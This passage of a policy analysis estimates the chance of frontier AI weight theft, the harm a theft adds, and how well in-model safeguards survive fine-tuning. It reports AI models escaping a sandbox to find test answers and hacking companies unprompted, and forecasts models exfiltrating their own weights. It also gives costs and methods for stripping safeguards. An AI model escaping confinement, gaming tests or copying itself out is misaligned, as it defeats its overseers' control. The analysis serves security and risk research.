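$$q = 1 - s^{12/t}$$

Dean's figure of a 95% chance of preventing theft over two months gives a 26.5% chance of theft over one year (1 − 0.95⁶) and 46% over two. These figures apply if the developer's security only just matches the attacker's class and the attacker never stops trying.

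A stricter reading of SL5 requires a defence to have an 80 to 90% chance of holding for two years against a top-priority state operation, which implies a 5 to 11% chance of theft each year. This is equivalent to a 98 to 99% chance of holding in each two-month period, whereas Dean asks for 95%. Two people who agree that a company has reached SL5 could therefore differ by a factor of two to five about how often thieves will succeed.

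The 26.5% depends heavily on the six attempts being independent, and there are good reasons to think they aren't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a defence has a hole any attacker of the class would find, and otherwise it has no hole at all. The first attempt then has a 5% chance of success. If it fails, the defence has no hole, so the other five attempts will fail too, and the annual theft probability stays at 5%.

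Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who fails may still have mapped the network, recruited someone or left a hidden way back in. If each failure adds two percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, six attempts have a 47% chance of producing a theft. A developer that notices an attempt can also learn from it, and may close several routes at once.

Large operations also don't fit into two-month periods, since RAND's definitions allow a year for an OC4 operation and several years for an OC5 operation. If a state spends ten months preparing and two months trying to copy the weights, that is one attempt a year under Dean's definition, and the annual figure is 5%. Compression can shorten the transfer of stolen weights, which makes any fixed time window less protective. I would treat 26.5% as a reasonable figure for persistent attackers rather than a prediction, because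 the same definition allows anything from 5% to nearly 50%.

### Polls and forecasting questions

Dean reports that 27 of the 30 participants at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024 responded to a statement that a state would "most likely" steal a frontier model's weights from an American developer before 2030. Of the 27, 21 (78%) agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the group's estimate of the probability of theft. If "most likely" means more than 50%, agreeing implied a chance of more than 13% a year that some state would steal weights from some American company. Spread evenly over four companies, that is a little over 3% a year for each.

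Forecasting sites cover narrower questions. Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* resolves to yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes the attacker stole the weights of a proprietary model. On 9 May 2026, the market price implied a 41% chance of this happening before 2027. The same rate over a full year gives a 56% chance, or about 18% for each company if all four are equally exposed.

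That price deserves little weight. Manifold uses play money, and one automated account moved the price from 43% to 40% with a bet of 78 units. The question also covers only announced thefts, so it leaves out any that a company never discovers or keeps quiet. It can include a theft from an earlier year if the theft happened after the question opened and the company discloses it in time.

| Starting figure | Annual equivalent | What it covers |
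|---|---|---|
| Dean: 5% chance of theft in two months | 26.5% | An attacker class against a developer at the matching level, with six independent attempts |
| Stricter reading of SL5: 10–20% in two years | 5–11% | A top-priority state operation against a developer at SL5 |
| Workshop poll: more than 50% before 2030 | More than 13% | Any state against any US company, according to those who agreed |
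| Manifold: 41% in just under eight months | 56% | An announcement by any of four companies |

Other questions are even harder to convert. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers weights that are "stolen or leaked" before 2030, so both a theft by a spy and a leak by an employee would count. It had only six forecasters in December 2024. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* requires the victim to have more than $500 million in annual revenue and authoritative sources to identify the thief as Russian and sophisticated, which a successful intelligence service would try to prevent.

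In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022), 57 forecasters put the chance of a leak or hack of Meta's OPT-175B language model before 2023 at 1%. No leak occurred, but a later Meta model leaked within months of that deadline.

### What the public record can show

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Manifold's question was still open in May 2026, so none of the four companies it covers had made a qualifying announcement by then.

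RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of a model approaching GPT-4's performance. Because a leak needs only one person with legitimate access to pass the file on, these cases are better evidence about insiders and trusted partners than about a hacker's chances of breaking into a guarded server.

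Attackers have also taken things other than weights. Thiergart described an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation.

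RAND's list of 38 vectors includes distillation because it covers copying a model by imitation as well as taking the file. By that definition, attackers may already have succeeded many times. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that distillation bypasses the defences built to protect weights because it doesn't need access to them. Distillation belongs with the ways a rival could catch up without theft. Including it in *q* would credit weight security with preventing distillation, which it can't do.

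The absence of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because thefts do not usually come to light. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Participants in the January 2025 poll gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. The public would presumably find out later, if at all.

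If *d* is the share of thefts that become public, the chance of an empty record after *n* company-years is

$$(1 - qd)^n$$

If five developers each faced a 26.5% annual probability of theft for three years (15 company-years), the chance of seeing no thefts would be 1% if every theft became public and 44% if only one in five did. With an annual probability of 10% and one in five thefts becoming public, the chance would be 74%. The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore strong evidence against frequent thefts that become public, but it does little to distinguish a 10% risk of covert state theft from a 26.5% risk. It is more informative about criminals, who often demand a ransom or try to sell what they steal.

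### How AI changes the attacker classes

RAND's classes combine skill, staff, money and access. AI can supply much of the skill and staff, so a weak attacker may become as capable as a stronger class at some tasks but not others. RAND's scores give a rough idea of which. If AI makes an OC2 hacker as good as an OC3 syndicate at finding zero-days, the score rises from 2 to 4, or from 20–40% to 60–80%. The same is true of finding existing flaws in machine-learning software. AI helps much less with bribing an employee, where the score rises from 1 to 4 between the two classes, because the hacker still needs money and someone willing to take it.

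Dean forecast how many top hackers the leading American developer's best model could replace on tasks that take a team about a month: fewer than one until April 2027, ten in August 2027 and 6,000 in December 2027. Ten people is the size of an OC3 team, and 6,000 is several times the size of an OC5 operation. The steep rise assumes that AI enormously speeds up its own development. Even then, 6,000 AI hackers wouldn't have a state's intercepted communications, legal cover or agents inside the company.

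AI models have since carried out several steps of real attacks without human direction. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how the OpenAI models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break into anything. They also hacked other companies. OpenAI took several days to realise they had escaped, which is another reason to doubt that developers would notice a quiet theft quickly.

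Those models had no guardrails and ran on a leading developer's computers, so an amateur can't easily get the same help. A hosted model may refuse to assist an attack. Still, RAND's scores reflect what was feasible in 2024, and its hacking scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low now.

More attackers at a given level of skill also means more attempts. If each group has a 2% chance of stealing the weights in a year, and AI raises the number of such groups from ten to 50, the chance of at least one theft that year rises from 18% to 64%. Developers can use AI to find and patch the same flaws first, and Dean tentatively expects the balance to favour defence during 2028. Until then, a company could drop a security level without removing any of its security measures, because the attackers those measures were meant to stop have improved.

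The model itself could also steal its weights, a threat that RAND's five classes of attacker leave out. Dean put the chance that the leading American developer's best model could copy itself out of its data centre at under 1% in December 2026 and 30% a year later. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the models in the Hugging Face attack had taken any OpenAI weights. Background checks on staff don't protect against theft by a model, but hardware limits on how fast data can leave a building would slow it down as they would a spy.

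## How much extra harm does one theft cause?

The extra harm from a theft, *H*, depends on who takes the weights, what they do with them and how long they would otherwise have waited for an equally capable model. Researchers have estimated what AI could add to cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but their estimates assume that every attacker has the model. Estimating *H* from them takes more assumptions, and the result can range from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars depending on those assumptions.

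### Kinds of harm

A stolen model could help someone start an epidemic, commit cybercrime or sabotage, or strengthen a state's army or economy. Biodefence and software hardening reduce only some of these risks.

| Kind of harm | Who would probably cause it | Effect of biodefence | Effect of software hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Terrorists, lone individuals, state weapons programmes | Reduces it | Little or none |
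| Cybercrime and sabotage | Criminals; states that attack infrastructure | None | Reduces it |
| Military or economic gain | A state, or companies it supports | None, unless the gain comes from biological weapons | Reduces only what depends on hacking, such as espionage |

For most of a state's gain, the societal share prevented (*r*) is therefore close to zero, so any protection has to come from preventing the theft or safeguards in the weights. This kind of harm is also the hardest to value. A state that uses a stolen model to run its hospitals better harms only the developer that loses sales, while a state that uses it to plan an invasion may do enormous harm. Analysts who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how much of a rival's gain to count as a loss.

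The thief's motive also affects how many people end up with the model. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and can charge less. An activist might publish the weights on principle, but Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to, since revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. Terrorists get no access from a state that keeps its copy secret, but anyone with enough hardware can use published weights.

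### Catch-up time

Models with public weights limit how long a thief's advantage can last, because anyone can download them. Since January 2026, the best public models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall measure of model capability.

The lag looks longer for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its 2026 tests of two open models and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI cautions that these results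 don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate cyber index.

The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, some of which may run them badly.

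These figures all measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, whereas *H* depends on how long open models will take to match a newly stolen model. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, scores 146.5, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. At that pace, about 1.1 points a month, open models would need about seven months to close an 8-point gap.

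Suppose a theft causes $2 billion of extra harm (an invented figure) in each month before the thief would have had an equal model anyway. *H* is then $8 billion for a 4-month lead and $24 billion for a 12-month lead.

The extra harm also depends on when the theft happens. If open models take four months to match a new release, a model stolen three months after release gives the thief a one-month advantage, and *H* is $2 billion. The same model stolen three months before release gives a seven-month advantage, and *H* is $14 billion. A developer therefore prevents more harm by protecting its unreleased models than by protecting the ones it already sells.

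### Distillation and stolen know-how

A state with capable AI companies of its own may not have to wait for an open model, because those companies could use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation can work well for general use but may be a poor substitute for theft if the aim is hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint British and American government tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. This may be because hosted American models refuse many requests to write attacks, which leaves a company that copies their answers with few examples to learn from, a gap that stolen weights would not have.

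Distillation also requires access to the better model's outputs, so a rival can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally. This is another reason stealing an unreleased model gives a longer lead.

Stolen know-how, such as a better training method, lets a rival build an equally capable model itself if it has enough data and computing power. Banerjee points out that the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A model trained on the company's internal documents would be an exception, because a thief could extract the secrets by questioning it. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets.

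If he is right, protecting the weights alone achieves less than it seems to. Suppose a rival would develop an equal model after 12 months on average, a rate of 1 per year in Commey's model of catch-up. If stolen know-how adds 0.5 to that rate, the average wait falls to 8 months. At $2 billion a month, *H* for the weights falls from $24 billion to $16 billion, because the rival would have caught up sooner without the weights. Stealing the know-how still does harm that securing the weights doesn't prevent.

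### Why a catastrophe breaks the proportion

The $2 billion example assumes that harm accumulates steadily, as it might with fraud, but the harm from one large attack can come all at once. Suppose a stolen model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, and the thief needs three months to turn them into an attack that does $50 billion of damage. Defenders with access to the same model finish fixing the flaws six months after the theft.

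The theft lets the attacker strike in month three. If an open substitute would have arrived in month two, the attacker could have struck in month five anyway, so the theft only brings the damage forward. If the substitute would have arrived in month four, the attacker would not have been ready until month seven, after the repairs, so the theft causes the entire $50 billion. The extra harm therefore jumps once the substitute takes more than three months to arrive, and it is the same at 12 months as at four.

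Rare disasters also make the average harm hard to estimate from past thefts. If one theft in a hundred leads to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, this adds $10 billion to *H*, more than the $8 billion from four months of ordinary harm at $2 billion a month. The other 99 thefts would cause no such catastrophe, so a run of mild incidents wouldn't show that *H* is small.

A state's gain can also outlast the catch-up time. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A state that used it for four months would complete research that would otherwise have taken 20 months, and it would keep the results after open models had caught up. This assumes the state has enough chips to run the model for all its researchers.

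### The cost of running a stolen model

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the cost of running models could make stolen weights much less valuable. Developers can improve a model's answers by spending more on training or by using more computing power each time the finished model performs a task (inference). Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while inference for each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls by a factor of about four each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be by far the larger expense for anyone using the model on the scale of a leading AI company.

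As a rule of thumb, he counts each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in initial training. A thief who can run only a hundredth of the intended inference therefore gets results like those of a model trained with about 1/25 of the computing.

The argument depends on training compute no longer growing, but it still seems to be growing in some places. Epoch AI's data include a speculative estimate that xAI used about 24 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Ord also says the effects are more ambiguous if developers use the extra inference during training, for example to generate better training data. The improvement then ends up in the weights, so the thief gets it without paying for the inference.

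Whether running costs restrain a state depends largely on what it wants to do with the model. AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, so 100,000 runs would cost $8.5 million, less than RAND's upper limit for a single OC4 operation. Running costs would hardly restrain a state that wanted the model for espionage, but they could restrain one that wanted to speed up all of its AI research or supply the model to its whole economy, especially if it were short of advanced chips. Ord's argument therefore applies more to a state's economic gain than to its ability to attack.

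A small group could never have trained a frontier model, so the training cost it avoids is a poor measure of what stolen weights are worth to it. It may also need very little inference. An OC2 hacker with $10,000 could pay for about 117 runs at $85 each, though attacking real targets would cost more than AISI's simulation, which had no active defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that didn't have them yet, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

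The main obstacle for such a group is getting enough hardware to run the model, such as the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The group could rent them, but that would leave records. Once it has the hardware, running costs limit how many attacks it can make much more than whether it can make one. Ord's argument therefore gives some reassurance about mass cybercrime but very little about a single catastrophic attack.

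### Estimates for cyberattacks

The most detailed numbers on AI and cybercrime come from a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They split a danger into specific scenarios, estimate the harm in each one without AI, and then estimate how much that harm increases when an attacker has a model that can pass certain tests.

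Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this to nine kinds of attack. In each, they multiply four factors:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

They estimate the chance that an attack succeeds from the chance of success at each step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiply together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. For example, four steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 41%. If AI raises each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 66%, so small improvements at many steps can greatly increase the overall chance.

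Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Asking people to do this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

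The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gave a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

| Scenario | Attacker class | Expected annual loss with the best AI of late 2025 | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
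| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Higher; the largest rise of the nine | Higher |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Higher | No improvement |
| Stealing passwords to sell | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | OC3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
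| Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower | No improvement |

Losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could pass every test they used. They found no consistent pattern across types of attacker, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

The two falls probably reflect the method more than how real attackers would behave. The simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder a top state's hackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which cut off some of the very large losses and lowered the average. In the one scenario where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the simulated results are too low, and advise against using the exact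 numbers for decisions. They also note that the chance and size of rare, very expensive attacks are hard to judge by intuition, and suggest modelling these separately.

The models partly suit the question of theft because they assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, as a thief would after removing its safeguards. But they compare having the AI with having almost no AI, while estimating *H* requires a comparison with the best AI model the thief could have used anyway. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario has the AI.

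Correcting for both can greatly reduce the figure. Suppose a type of attack costs $10 billion a year without AI, $15 billion if all attackers use open models and $20 billion if they all have the stolen model. The stolen model then adds $5 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion over a four-month lead. If the thief is responsible for only a tenth of these attacks and doesn't share the weights, *H* falls to about $170 million.

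### Evidence on biological attacks

The best experiment so far found a wide gap between knowing about viruses and being able to make one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked with a virus used as a laboratory tool. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

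In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

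The trial is good evidence that a stolen mid-2025 model wouldn't have given most novices the skills of a virologist. It's weaker evidence about current models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that scores on a test of practical virology knowledge rose from about 30% for a 2024 model to about 52% for a 2026 one. It finds large gains in access to information but low and uncertain gains across the whole process of making and using a weapon, and the latter don't rise steadily from one model generation to the next.

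*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that organised groups can pool their skills and make better use of the same information than a lone attacker. States may gain proportionally less because they already know so much, but a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with specialists and advanced laboratories.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies one part of this danger, the risk that individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti starts with the number of people at various levels of scientific training. He then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic and how many people it would kill.

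Righetti models a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or technology degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers write workable plans. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. The web summary from GovAI, which published the study, gives slightly different figures of about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion.

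The trial found no sign that mid-2025 models reach Righetti's threshold, but it was too small to rule this out. The upper end of its range for the three core tasks was 2.62 times the internet group's success rate of 6.6%. That is about 17%, an increase of just over ten percentage points.

The $100 billion figure also assumes that the capability is available to potential attackers everywhere for a year, so it isn't the harm from one theft. If a thief published weights that crossed the threshold four months before an open model did, the harm would be about a third of that, or $33 billion. A 10% chance of this would add $3.3 billion to *H*. If a state stole the weights and kept them secret, the added harm from lone attackers would be close to zero. Righetti's estimate leaves out state biological weapons, so it can't be used to estimate the harm the state itself might do.

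### Could better security intensify the race?

Better weight security could also encourage states to race harder to build powerful AI. If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing matters less. Good security makes the advantage last, so both sides have more reason to hurry.

This would have two opposing effects on *H*. A rival that spends more on its own models catches up sooner, which lowers the harm from a theft. But if the leading models also improve faster, each month of advantage becomes more valuable. Suppose racing shortens catch-up time from 12 months to 9 and raises the monthly harm from $2 billion to $3 billion. *H* then rises from $24 billion to $27 billion, whereas it would fall to $18 billion if the monthly harm stayed the same.

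Security could still be worth buying, because it makes theft less likely. If it halves the annual theft probability from 20% to 10%, the expected loss from theft falls from $4.8 billion a year to $2.7 billion, even with the higher *H*. But racing would outweigh that $2.1 billion saving if it added more than that to other harms, such as accidents with models that developers didn't test properly. Those harms don't result from theft, so an analyst who looked only at *H* would miss them.

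Poor security can also encourage haste. A developer that expects to lose its weights has a reason to use a new model before anyone copies it, while one with a secure lead can use some of that time for safety tests. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader would slow down if it felt safe and whether its rival would respond by speeding up.

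## How much of that harm can safeguards inside the model prevent?

Safeguards inside the model probably do little to limit the harm from a state that steals it, because a group able to carry out the theft can usually afford to retrain the copy to remove them. They may do much more against weaker groups, but nobody has measured how much. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This costs developers little and resists retraining far better than other safeguards, but researchers have reversed its effect, at least in part, for less than $1,000.

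### What a thief escapes

The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* protects a hosted model in several ways, most of which depend on the developer's own servers. The paper also discusses unlearning and filtering training data as options.

| Protection | Where it works | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Developer's service | Gone |
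| Classifiers that block harmful requests and answers | Separate models on the developer's servers | Gone |
| Account bans and reports to the police | Developer's service | Gone |
| Rewards for finding weaknesses, and daily repairs | Developer's service | No further repairs |
| Refusal training | Weights | Travels with the copy |
| Unlearning (training that suppresses knowledge the model already has) | Weights | Travels with the copy |
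| Filtered training data | Weights, which never learned the material | Travels with the copy |

An important effect of theft is that the developer can no longer repair the safeguards. The imaginary developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. That gives the developer time to fix the problem or restrict access, but it can do neither with a stolen copy.

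Refusal training and unlearning come after the main training, so a thief who steals an earlier copy gets a model without them. Filtering the training data protects every copy trained on that data, but it doesn't help if the developer also keeps an unfiltered version for trusted biologists and the thief steals that one.

### Refusal training and unlearning

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers consistently need no more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, to undo safeguards added after the main training. This is probably because these methods hide knowledge without removing it.

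Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics. It quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text unrelated to biology, so a thief could disable it by accident while adapting the model for another purpose. These methods may still hinder people who run the stolen copy without changing it, but *m* should be close to zero for anyone who can fine-tune the model.

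### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model is harder to corrupt if it never learned dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of documents. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents, while the strictest version removed every flagged document.

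The filtering was cheap. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $12,000 at $4 per chip-hour. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the same percentage of GPT-4's reported $78 million in computing would be about $650,000. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the computing needed to filter a document doesn't depend on the model's size. Filtering out more topics would raise the percentage.

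The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood.

That costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50 and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

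They expect good data to be the larger obstacle. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the public dataset used in the attack, along with its companion datasets and tests. An attacker who had to assemble a similar dataset might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, and truly dangerous material could be harder still to collect. How good the data has to be is unknown.

The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a thief could use a search tool to replace some of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool directly, which reduces what the model adds. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The models were small and fairly weak,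 and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons rather than the ability to make one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rearranging a model's weights can slow fine-tuning without removing any data or changing the model's answers. Some of the filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore come from how their weights happened to be arranged rather than from the filtering, and an attacker who found a better arrangement might need fewer steps.

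### Stronger filters in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and none that they could detect in more distant subjects.

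An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the missing ability in the filtered model as in a model protected by unlearning, which is one of the easiest safeguards to reverse. The factor of 7,000 does not measure how hard the filter is to undo.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also trained the model to be bad at medicine. After every 50 steps of the main training, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. If that step costs as much as an ordinary one, this adds about 2% to the cost of training. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

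| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Filtering plus unlearning | Filtering plus suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression took 20 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as document filtering alone, and the gap widened with each increase in size. Suppression did little damage to general ability. But the fine-tuning used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train that model. Processing them would take roughly 40 seconds on one H100 chip and cost about 4 cents. The token count may somewhat understate the protection, since the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one when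 the test ended.

Maiwald and colleagues studied much more specialised models, which learn patterns in proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost ability. It required less than $80 of computing for the largest model and about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. These figures exclude the work of finding the data, most of which is public.

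Nobody has run such an attack on a filtered frontier model, but its cost can be roughly estimated. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 145 times as much computing per token as one with 6.9 billion, so the $50 attack from *Deep Ignorance* would cost around $7,000 on the larger model. If the larger model also needed ten times as many tokens, the cost would be about $70,000. That might stop a lone hacker but not a crime syndicate with $1 million. The number of tokens is hard to predict because the studies disagree. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less.

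### Where the $760 figure comes from

Evo 2 is a public model trained on the genomes of many species. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. According to a widely repeated claim, a non-expert restored the missing knowledge in one weekend for $760.

The $760 figure comes from *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, which describes a repeat of an earlier experiment. In 2025, Black and other colleagues had shown that fine-tuning partly restores the missing ability. That work took Black, an expert, several weeks. Lukosiute then did much the same with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The agent never refused to help, and the $760 covers both its use and the computing.

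The result is weaker than the claim suggests. Lukosiute had no background in biology, but she had worked as an AI engineer and could use published code that hadn't existed when Black did the original work. The model's performance clearly improved on the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was small enough to be due to chance. Righetti and colleagues consider the actual danger low, partly because other public models already perform better.

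Scale AI reports a far lower cost for the same version of Evo 2, under $4 for less than an hour on one H100 chip. Much of the difference may come from trial and error and from how much recovery each team was aiming for.

The coding agent affects *m* more than the price does. Someone who couldn't have fine-tuned a model alone may now be able to with an agent's help, so an estimate of *m* for amateurs and small groups could be out of date within a year. A stolen frontier model is probably a good coding agent itself, and might help the thief remove its own safeguards.

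### From effort to prevented harm

None of these experiments gives a value for *m*, because they measure the effort of removing a safeguard and not the harm that follows. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and his co-authors, makes a similar conversion for hosted models. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Their expected annual harm is

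$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage from a successful one. The curve *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and the distribution *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Most of them presumably give up early, so a safeguard that adds a few weeks could put off many attackers without stopping the most determined.

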